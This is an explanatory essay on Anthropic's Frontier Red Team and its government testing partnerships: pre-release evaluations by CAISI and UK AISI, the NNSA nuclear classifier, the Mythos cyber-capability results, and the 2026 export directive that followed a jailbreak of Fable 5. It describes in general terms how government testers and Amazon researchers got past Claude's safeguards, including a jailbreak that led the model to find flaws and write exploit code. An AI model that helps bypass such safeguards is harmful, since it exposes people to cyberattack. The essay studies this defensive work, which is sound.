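# Logan Graham on Anthropic's national-security partnerships with governments

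## Who Logan Graham is and why Graham wants governments involved

Logan Graham is a machine-learning researcher who heads the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. The team measures how the most capable models could be misused, for instance for hacking or making biological weapons, and publishes warnings about these dangers. Graham argues that a company cannot do this work alone because some of the knowledge needed to judge a danger is secret and held by government agencies. Graham therefore wants those agencies to test frontier models (the most capable general models at a given time) before their public release. Graham also argues that the United States and its allies must keep their lead over China in AI. Graham makes this case most fully in testimony given on 17 December 2025 to two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives, which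 appears in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

Graham's CV, submitted to Congress with the testimony, lists an economics degree from the University of British Columbia, a Rhodes Scholarship and an Oxford doctorate in engineering science, with a thesis on causality and interpretability in machine learning. In 2019, during the doctorate, Graham held short research jobs at X (Google's research lab) and at Babylon Health in London. From July 2020 to July 2022 Graham was a special adviser to the Prime Minister at 10 Downing Street, responsible for artificial intelligence, research funding and technology security, and by his own account wrote the UK's National AI Strategy. He has headed the Frontier Red Team since November 2022, though he probably didn't have a full team at that point. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*,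 which dates from July 2023 or later, says an unnamed former UK government official was still "launching a new research team" for the company. By the time of the hearing Graham had 15 researchers and dozens of outside contractors.

### What the team does

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it do harm or fail. In ordinary computer security, a red team plays the attacker to find holes in its own organisation's defences. Goldman (2025) reported in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models* that Graham says the Frontier Red Team differs because it protects society from Anthropic's own products. Its researchers ask how a model could help someone cause harm, and what new things models will be able to do next year.

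Graham described this work to Congress as building "an early warning system for advanced risks from AI". The team covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to pursue a goal without human direction. In cybersecurity, researchers give a model hacking tasks they might give a person, then repeat the tests with each new model to track the trend.

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reports that in under a year, Claude went from solving less than a quarter of a public set of hacking puzzles for high-school competitions to solving nearly all of them. On Cybench, a harder public set, the newest model solved about a third within five attempts, up from about five percent for its predecessor a year earlier. In biology, Claude overtook expert virologists within a year on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The team still judged that no current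 model substantially raised national-security risks. In one small trial, even the best weapons plan from a novice with access to Claude contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

These results affect which safeguards Anthropic applies to its models. Under the company's responsible scaling policy, a model that approaches a set threshold of ability must have stricter measures to stop or detect harmful use. According to Goldman, the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under stricter safeguards than any earlier model, a step the company called "precautionary and provisional".

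### Its place in the company

When Goldman wrote in September 2025, the Frontier Red Team belonged to Anthropic's policy division under cofounder Jack Clark, while the company's other safety and security teams answered to its technical leadership. The team also had explicit orders to publicise its findings, and Graham said he knew of no other team with that job.

Several outside experts told Goldman that the arrangement also helps Anthropic be heard in Washington. Wendy Anderson, a former Defense Department staffer, said that companies that put safety and transparency at their core "help shape the rules" and that trust determines who gets the most valuable government work. Jen Weedon, who researches red-teaming at Columbia University, thought the placement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and said it "shows how security and safety talk doubles as strategy". A week earlier, Anthropic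 (2025) had announced an advisory council of eleven former senators and senior defence, intelligence and energy officials, partly to deepen its public-sector partnerships. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of scaring lawmakers into rules that would hurt rivals, and Amodei called Huang's comments "an outrageous lie".

Critics allege a commercial interest, and Clark has acknowledged one. He told Goldman that he expects the team's published work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI systems, though he put safety first among its purposes. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, but it does mean that Anthropic's findings about its own models carry more weight when someone with no commercial stake repeats the tests. That is a good reason for government testing, though Graham did not give it to Congress.

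In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team, along with its researchers on economics and the social effects of AI, into the new Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. Public Policy, which handles company positions on subjects such as export controls, now has a separate head, Sarah Heck. The team that measures dangers is therefore no longer in the same department as the company's lobbyists, but its intended audience still includes policymakers. On its current page, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the team commits to supplying evidence to "decision-makers in national security, policy, and industry".

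### The government bodies

Three agencies recur in Graham's case.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests AI models for abilities that bear on national security. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Department of Commerce. In written answers to Congress after a June 2025 hearing, Anthropic (2025) said that its agreement with CAISI dates from August 2024 and covers testing both before and after a model's release.

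The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, does similar work for the British government. Both bodies examine safeguards as well as abilities. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how their staff looked for weaknesses in the system that guards Claude against misuse. On the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form* (2025), Graham described both arrangements as voluntary and "non-compensatory", meaning that neither side pays the other.

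The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, looks after the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent nuclear terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons. It can run tests in classified settings and has tested Claude this way.

### The argument

Graham did not present the case to Congress as a chain of premises, and some of its links come from the team's March 2025 post, which nobody signed. The testimony itself is in Graham's name, but Graham gave it as Anthropic's representative, and most of it speaks of what "we" believe. Put together, the reasoning runs like this:

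1. **Abilities grow fast, so tests must come before release.** Graham told Congress that two years earlier models had mostly failed at basic cybersecurity tasks, that a year later they did them reliably, and that in 2025 they began to beat humans in some head-to-head contests.
2. **In some fields, judging the danger takes secret knowledge.** The team made this point about nuclear weapons, where the government did the red-teaming itself because the information is so sensitive. Graham made it about cybersecurity.
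3. **Governments hold that knowledge and companies do not.** In Graham's words, the intelligence community and agencies such as the Energy Department "possess unique expertise to evaluate how adversaries could exploit AI models".
4. **Both sides gain.** The government sees what models can do. The company, Graham said, can launch them "more rapidly and with enhanced confidence".

The conclusion is that governments should test frontier models before release, and that Congress should put the arrangement on a permanent footing.

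The speed of progress is the best-supported part of Graham's case. In March 2025 the team thought no model was dangerous enough to raise national-security risks substantially. By April 2026 its judgement had changed. In a July 2026 television interview, covered in Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, Graham said that in April Anthropic had for the first time seen a model that could attack and exploit weaknesses in people's computers and phones, and that this led the team to release it differently. Warnings based only on released models would have come too late.

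Fast progress is a reason to test early, but it does not show that a government has to be the one testing. That depends on the claim about secret knowledge, which is much stronger in some fields than in others. The claim is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons, and the government agrees. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" in a statement to Axios for *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

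In biology, by contrast, the tests that Anthropic described in March 2025 relied on private expertise. An organisation called SecureBio designed the virology test, a firm called Sepal AI supplied trial participants, and biodefence specialists judged the results. For hacking, the team worked with Carnegie Mellon University and used public puzzles alongside its own. Graham's claim about cybersecurity is accordingly more modest. He said that the sensitivity of the information puts CAISI and the US government "in an advantageous position", not that nobody else can do the job. He did not specify the information, but he probably meant what agencies know about the methods and targets of foreign hackers. A company could learn some of that through briefings without handing over the testing.

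The promise of speed covers two different claims. The team writes in its post that its work helps Anthropic "move faster, not slower". If the company writes its tests in advance and commits to thresholds that trigger more security, it does not have to work out what to do when a worrying result arrives. In his testimony, Graham further claims that government testing speeds up releases too. Neither the post nor the testimony includes a comparison with releases that went without such tests, so the size of any gain is unknown.

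In at least one case, testing delayed a release. Hvylya's *A Bioweapons Scare in a Hotel Room*, which retells a TIME magazine investigation, describes how a controlled trial in February 2025 suggested that a coming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. Members of the team spent hours on the results in a hotel room and still could not say whether the model was safe. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days. The "faster, not slower" post appeared the following month and discusses the same model. Ten days is a short delay for such a serious question, and planning may well have kept it that short. Still, tests speed up a release mainly when they find no serious problems, and they ought to slow it down when they do.

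### Three requests

In the oral testimony Graham named three things that "should be done immediately":

- **Government testing.** Congress should write CAISI's testing of models for national-security abilities into law and expand it.
- **Threat intelligence.** AI companies and the US government should have stronger channels for telling each other about signs of misuse, like those that already exist for critical infrastructure.
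- **Models in defenders' hands.** Industry should make its models useful to the people who protect computer systems, and get the models to them.

Graham attached a warning to all three, drawn from the case that had brought him to the hearing, a Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude. The last is a request more to industry than to Congress, and Anthropic has since acted on it. In 2026 the company began Project Glasswing, which gave selected cyber defenders early access to a powerful model so that they could repair their systems before others got the model. US intelligence agencies took part in tests under the same project, and here the company was helping the government by supplying an ability that the agencies wanted. An unnamed official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems within hours, according to an Associated Press story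 that KIRO 7 carried in June 2026.

Graham's list changed after the hearing. In a written answer to a congressman, which the House Committee on Homeland Security printed with the testimony, Graham again asked for testing and shared intelligence, and this time wanted Congress to authorise CAISI permanently. Export controls on advanced chips replaced the item on defenders in third place. Graham's argument also extends beyond the United States. Asked at the hearing about work with other countries, Graham said that joint testing of models with democratic allies was among the collaborations that had "helped the most".

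Anthropic's demands have since become stronger than Graham's. In December 2025 Graham defended voluntary agreements, and the later written answer offered Anthropic's agreement with CAISI as a model for others to copy. In its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in outside evaluators and answer to the government. The same month Amodei called for mandatory audits and for government power to stop dangerous models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Graham's request in the July interview with Fox Business was milder, that industry work with government to decide on testing standards.

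## Testing of Claude by US and UK institutes before release

No law requires Anthropic to let CAISI or UK AISI test Claude. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had also submitted models to CAISI by mid-2026, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Taft.

### What the testers get

Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that the work began as consultation and grew into access at several stages of a model's development. Government testers see prototypes of safeguards and receive several versions of the same model, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them, so they can measure the model's abilities and the safeguards' effectiveness separately. Anthropic also gives them design documents, a list of known weaknesses, and its detailed rules on which requests Claude should refuse. During tests they can read the scores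 that Anthropic's classifiers (AI systems that sort conversations into harmful and harmless) give to each exchange. The two sides have been in touch daily at critical moments.

An outsider who attacks the public version of Claude lacks this access and mostly sees refusals. The government testers found weaknesses in the safeguards before and after release, and Anthropic fixed them, in one case by redesigning part of the system. Some of the testers' success probably comes from their access, which Anthropic could also give to a trusted private tester. The company credits the rest to their background in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the study of likely attackers.

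Anthropic has also used the institutes' results in a decision about safeguards. Under its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level. Both institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release in early 2025, and Anthropic "drew on this analysis" when it chose the level. The Frontier Red Team thought at the time that Anthropic's models were approaching the threshold for level three but had not crossed it. The team did not say what the institutes had found, or whether Anthropic would have chosen a different level without their results.

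### What happens after a bad result

Testers' access largely supports Graham's claim that both sides learn from the work, but not the claim that releases come sooner. In a written statement printed by the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham also recommended a permanent CAISI and transparency standards under which the largest developers would disclose how they test for national-security risks and what they find. Graham called the standards "light-touch guardrails".

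The written statement contains no rule for what happens when a test goes badly. If CAISI finds that a model can do something dangerous, it can tell Anthropic and warn other agencies. Anthropic then decides whether to release the model. A law that made CAISI permanent would protect the centre from closure by a future administration, but Anthropic would still make the release decision unless Congress added new powers. Companies still have some reason to follow CAISI's advice, because ignoring it could damage their reputation and lead to action by agencies that do have legal powers.

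Anthropic and the US government, not CAISI, decided the outcome of the two frontier releases in dispute in 2026. Anthropic chose to hold back a model in April. In June the government forced two other models off the market, based on evidence from researchers at Amazon.

### April 2026: Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and limited access to the cyber defenders in Project Glasswing.

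The decision shows that a company can act quickly on its own warnings without needing an outside body's approval. But a less cautious developer could have sold the same model to anyone, and the testing agreements would not have prevented it.

Holding a model back also attracts attention to it. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to sell implies that it is very capable, and the people making that judgement work for the company that will eventually sell it. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, was cautious about the company's description, writing that Anthropic "claims" Mythos is too powerful for general release.

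The best answer to the charge of hype is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The harder kind of test simulates an attack on a whole company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office network before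 reaching the industrial part.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to Shah, this version completed the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial simulation in three of ten.

So the advance was real, but it is harder to say whether it justified holding the model back, because the simulated networks had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In February 2026 the institute had estimated that the hacking ability of frontier models was doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude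 Mythos becomes the first AI model*. GPT-5.5 was on public sale by June, so a critic could fairly ask why Anthropic withheld its model when a rival sold one that had also beaten the trend. A partial answer is that the newer Mythos outperformed GPT-5.5 in the institute's tests.

CAISI publishes assessments of Chinese models but does not appear to have published one of Mythos. The British results are therefore the main government evidence the public can examine.

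### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump responded to the new hacking abilities with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to build, among other things, a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify.

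The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company could give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before giving it to other trusted partners, which the company and the government would choose together. This resembles Project Glasswing, except that the government would get access first. Anthropic later said it had worked with officials on the approach for about ten weeks up to the end of June, so the work would have started roughly two weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview.

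The order gives Graham much of what he had asked for, but it assigns the classified tests to a process in which the NSA director makes the key decision, rather than to the permanent CAISI he wanted. CAISI leads "unclassified evaluations", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the centre's new name, in use by November 2026. It also works with the intelligence agencies and the Departments of Defense and Energy on methods and evaluations. Graham's case for government testing depends on secret knowledge, but if secrecy is the reason a company cannot do the testing itself, that supports the NSA's process better than it supports a permanent CAISI. The stronger arguments for CAISI are its independence from the developers and its experience with their models.

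The president also specified that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the government used a different legal power to take a model off the market.

### June 2026: the government stops two models

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

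At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Export controls normally limit the supply of goods or technology to foreign countries and persons. This directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI.

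The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which the company published the same day. Anthropic understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It objected on three grounds:

- **The finding was minor.** The method had led Fable 5 to identify a few simple software flaws, which other public models could find without any jailbreak.
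- **The standard was impossible to meet.** No developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that one narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments".
- **The process was wrong.** Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

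Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, gives the fullest account of the evidence. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's statement of 12 June had not mentioned that code. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

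If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, and the objection on the first ground succeeds. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, while its newest product was off the market. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence in a report by CAISI.

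A short pause while experts investigated may have been justified. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, and that Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. An official who learned that someone had bypassed those safeguards could not immediately know the extent of the bypass. But that uncertainty doesn't explain why the government gave the company no specifics, or why it chose a rule based on nationality for an unrelated problem.

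The affair is awkward for Graham's argument because the testing he recommends had already happened. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic had said publicly that narrower ones would probably turn up. One did three days after the release, and the government acted as though the tests had settled nothing. The testers had not missed a catastrophe, but no one had agreed in advance which kind of failure should stop a release and which agency makes that decision. Without such an agreement, early testing could not give Anthropic the "enhanced confidence" that Graham had described to Congress.

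### How the two sides settled it

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests as harmful, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, as a safety margin, and users had complained. By the company's own reasoning, the government's intervention made the product somewhat worse for ordinary programmers in order to block something that weaker models could do anyway.

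*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Although Anthropic received an order rather than a request, this makes it harder to see the June directive purely as hostility towards the company, which the Pentagon has separately designated a supply-chain risk.

To avoid a repeat, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft has four measures:

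- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can already do.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique makes possible.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could get hold of the technique.

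Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score close to zero on the first measure and low on the second. A scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, but it would not have settled who would make the final decision. For now, the companies it would apply to are writing it themselves.

For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, Anthropic separately promised to give government officials longer early access to the model and its safeguards, and to assign technical staff to help them. It will also notify officials of serious jailbreaks and supply computing power for government tests. It promised to work with officials and other developers on a shared voluntary standard for security and testing. Graham's call in July for industry and government to decide on testing standards together was in line with this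 recent commitment.

The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the list of hacking tests secret makes sense, since publishing it would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. There is less reason to hide the rules on who does the testing, how long it lasts and what happens if a model fails.

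### Voluntary and mandatory testing in December 2026

Congress has taken up Graham's request for a permanent CAISI. On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles for AI legislation that include a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Members of both parties therefore support some kind of federal testing. In late November NIST still described the centre's work with developers as based on voluntary agreements.

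The White House prefers to keep AI safety commitments voluntary. On 29 September it published an accord of such commitments, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). On that occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December the administration gave each company until the end of the month to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

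Anthropic signed the accord, but it also wrote in its post of 30 June that rules on testing and jailbreaks should become "strong regulation" and apply equally to every frontier developer. The company has an interest in this because equal rules would also bind competitors that now test less. Jensen Huang's complaint about rules that hurt rivals applies here. Still, Anthropic's experience in June is a good argument for its position.

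The June directive weakens supporters' argument that voluntary testing spares developers from slow and burdensome licensing. Anthropic had cooperated with government testers for almost two years and still lost its newest models for nearly three weeks, without a published standard or a detailed explanation. The government can evidently stop a release under its existing powers. A testing law could specify the grounds for doing so in advance and give companies a way to contest the decision. It could also be slow or set its thresholds badly, and Congress would have to revise it often to keep up with the models. Even so, a company planning a release would probably be better off with a known procedure than with one that officials improvise.

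## Nuclear risk and the need for classified expertise

Graham's claim about secret knowledge is strongest for nuclear weapons. Suppose a tester asks Claude about a problem in weapon design and gets a fluent, detailed answer. The answer is dangerous mainly if it is correct, and the correct answer is classified. A physicist who has never seen it can judge only whether Claude's answer sounds plausible, and so may flag a wrong answer as dangerous or miss an ordinary-looking detail that a bomb-maker would need.

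For its biology tests, Anthropic could hire private specialists who knew the answers. But most people who know in detail how nuclear weapons work are bound to secrecy, and even telling the company that Claude got something right could reveal classified information.

Graham told Congress that the intelligence community and the Energy Department have "unique expertise", a phrase Anthropic had used before. Marina Favaro, its head of national security policy, told Axios in November 2024 that the federal government has "unique expertise" for evaluating "certain national security risks". Favaro was talking about the nuclear work, whereas Graham applied the idea to intelligence agencies and misuse in general, where the evidence is thinner.

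The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But a clearance does not give access to all classified information, because people must also need the information for their work. Even a cleared employee could not write classified information into a safeguard that runs on the company's ordinary servers, so someone in government has to decide what Anthropic may use there.

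### How NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier

The work began in April 2024, when NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet. They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot due to run until February 2025. Amazon Web Services helped prepare Claude for government use, and the tests took place in a top secret environment, where Anthropic believed no frontier model had been used before. There, testers could ask classified questions and compare Claude's replies with what the government knows. Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

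After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a safeguard. Anthropic describes the steps in a post on the Frontier Red Team's website, though its Policy and Safeguards teams built the tool. First, NNSA drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish a conversation about developing weapons from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. The company could therefore use conclusions NNSA had drawn from classified information without receiving the information itself.

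Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier. Checking it was awkward because NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share users' conversations. So the company took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the scores to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The developers refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

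When Anthropic announced the project in August 2025, the classifier was already monitoring some real Claude traffic. The company planned to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, so that other developers could build similar safeguards with NNSA.

### Reading the test results

In the test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* notes that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts as benign.

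Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the errors made up both 3.8% of all the prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones. About 73% of the prompts were therefore harmful. Anthropic gives the total only as "hundreds". If it was 300, roughly 219 prompts were harmful and 81 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones.

The system flagged none of the 81 harmless prompts. Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but the test was too small to establish that. When a test finds no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate, with 95% confidence, at three divided by the number of trials, which here is about 3.7%.

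Small error rates matter because, as Anthropic says, nuclear conversations are rare. If ten in a million conversations were harmful, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a hundred would be real. At 3.7%, there would be about 37,000 false alarms. Anthropic has not published the false-alarm rate across all traffic, which may be far lower because most conversations with Claude are clearly unrelated to bomb-making.

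The classifier produced false alarms in use. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic's second step, hierarchical summarisation, reviews several flagged conversations together, and it recognised these as harmless. Many false alarms are tolerable if each leads only to another automated check, but they would be a serious problem if each blocked a user or prompted a report to the authorities. Anthropic has seen that problem elsewhere. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and the company had to arrange suitable access.

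There is less evidence on how many harmful conversations the classifier catches in real use. Anthropic's red-teamers, unaware that it was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts and the classifier caught them, but Anthropic gives no catch rate for this episode. The 94.8% from the main test probably somewhat overstates how well the classifier works in real use, because the test prompts were based on NNSA's examples and the developers adjusted the classifier between rounds. A careful spy would avoid sounding like those examples and might spread a project over many innocent-looking questions.

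### Objections to the nuclear tests

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected in WIRED that a model never trained on nuclear secrets will show little when someone probes it. If so, a reassuring result probably reflects the model's lack of information and doesn't show that the testers asked the right questions.

Khlaaf is right that a reassuring result proves little. But a model can be dangerous without having been trained on secrets, if it can work out part of one from public physics and engineering. Only people who know the secret would notice that it had. They would also have to test each new model, since a failure by Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 is weak evidence about models two years newer. Khlaaf's objection applies less to the classifier, which looks for people seeking help with weapons. A company would want to know about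 them even if Claude could tell them nothing useful.

Critics also object that outsiders cannot check secret findings. The partnership gives Anthropic a reputation for care and NNSA a role in a fashionable field, so both have some reason to present it as a success. The questions and answers have to stay secret, but it is harder to defend keeping the verdict secret too. NNSA could publish a plain rating of each model, or let people outside both organisations who hold clearances, such as congressional staff, read the results.

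These safeguards also have limits. A bomb-maker needs enriched uranium or plutonium as well as knowledge, and no chatbot can supply those materials. The classifier covers only Claude, so it does nothing about open-weight models run on private machines. It is probably still worthwhile, since it seems cheap to run and the harm it guards against is enormous, but it is a modest addition to the existing controls on nuclear material.

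### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the nuclear work was caught up in a dispute with another department, the Pentagon, over other uses of Claude. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, had asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

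The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

Within days, NNSA told its teams to "pause work" that it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI, and sent the company "stop-work" orders. The wording suggests that Claude was also being used on NNSA-funded projects other than the tests of Claude itself. The Energy Department's national laboratories, which do much of the country's nuclear research, had also helped develop the classifier. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses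 of Anthropic technology". The spokesperson cited the president's direction and did not complain about the nuclear work.

The court's account does not list the projects that stopped, though the testing partnership was very likely among them. Anthropic could keep running the classifier, which was already on its own systems, but it could not expect new risk indicators from NNSA or classified tests of new models while the orders were in effect. It announced Mythos Preview five weeks later.

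### The two sides' reasons

Hegseth argued publicly that the president and the military, not a company, decide how the United States fights. Thayer (2026) defended this view for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer argued that a supplier which keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system creates "operational uncertainty".

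One disputed example was whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile fired at the United States. Salem, citing the Washington Post, writes that the standoff came to a head over this question. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. If his account is accurate, the offer was poor, because a missile attack leaves little time for a phone call.

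Michael based the formal designation on a different worry, which he explained in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and that its leadership had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports linked this questioning to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

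Amodei argued on the company's behalf that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the restrictions were based on knowledge of how the models fail and were not a judgement on the Pentagon's expertise. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

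Thayer's point is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere, but a much weaker reason to call Anthropic a security threat. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. Government lawyers conceded that Claude itself is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

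Testing could have addressed part of Michael's worry. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers already test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and Lin noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why this testing would miss drift or hidden biases. Graham recommends government testing mainly to protect the public from misuse. Here, testing would also have helped the government decide whether it could rely on Claude. None of these arguments was a reason for NNSA to stop studying whether Claude could help someone build a bomb.

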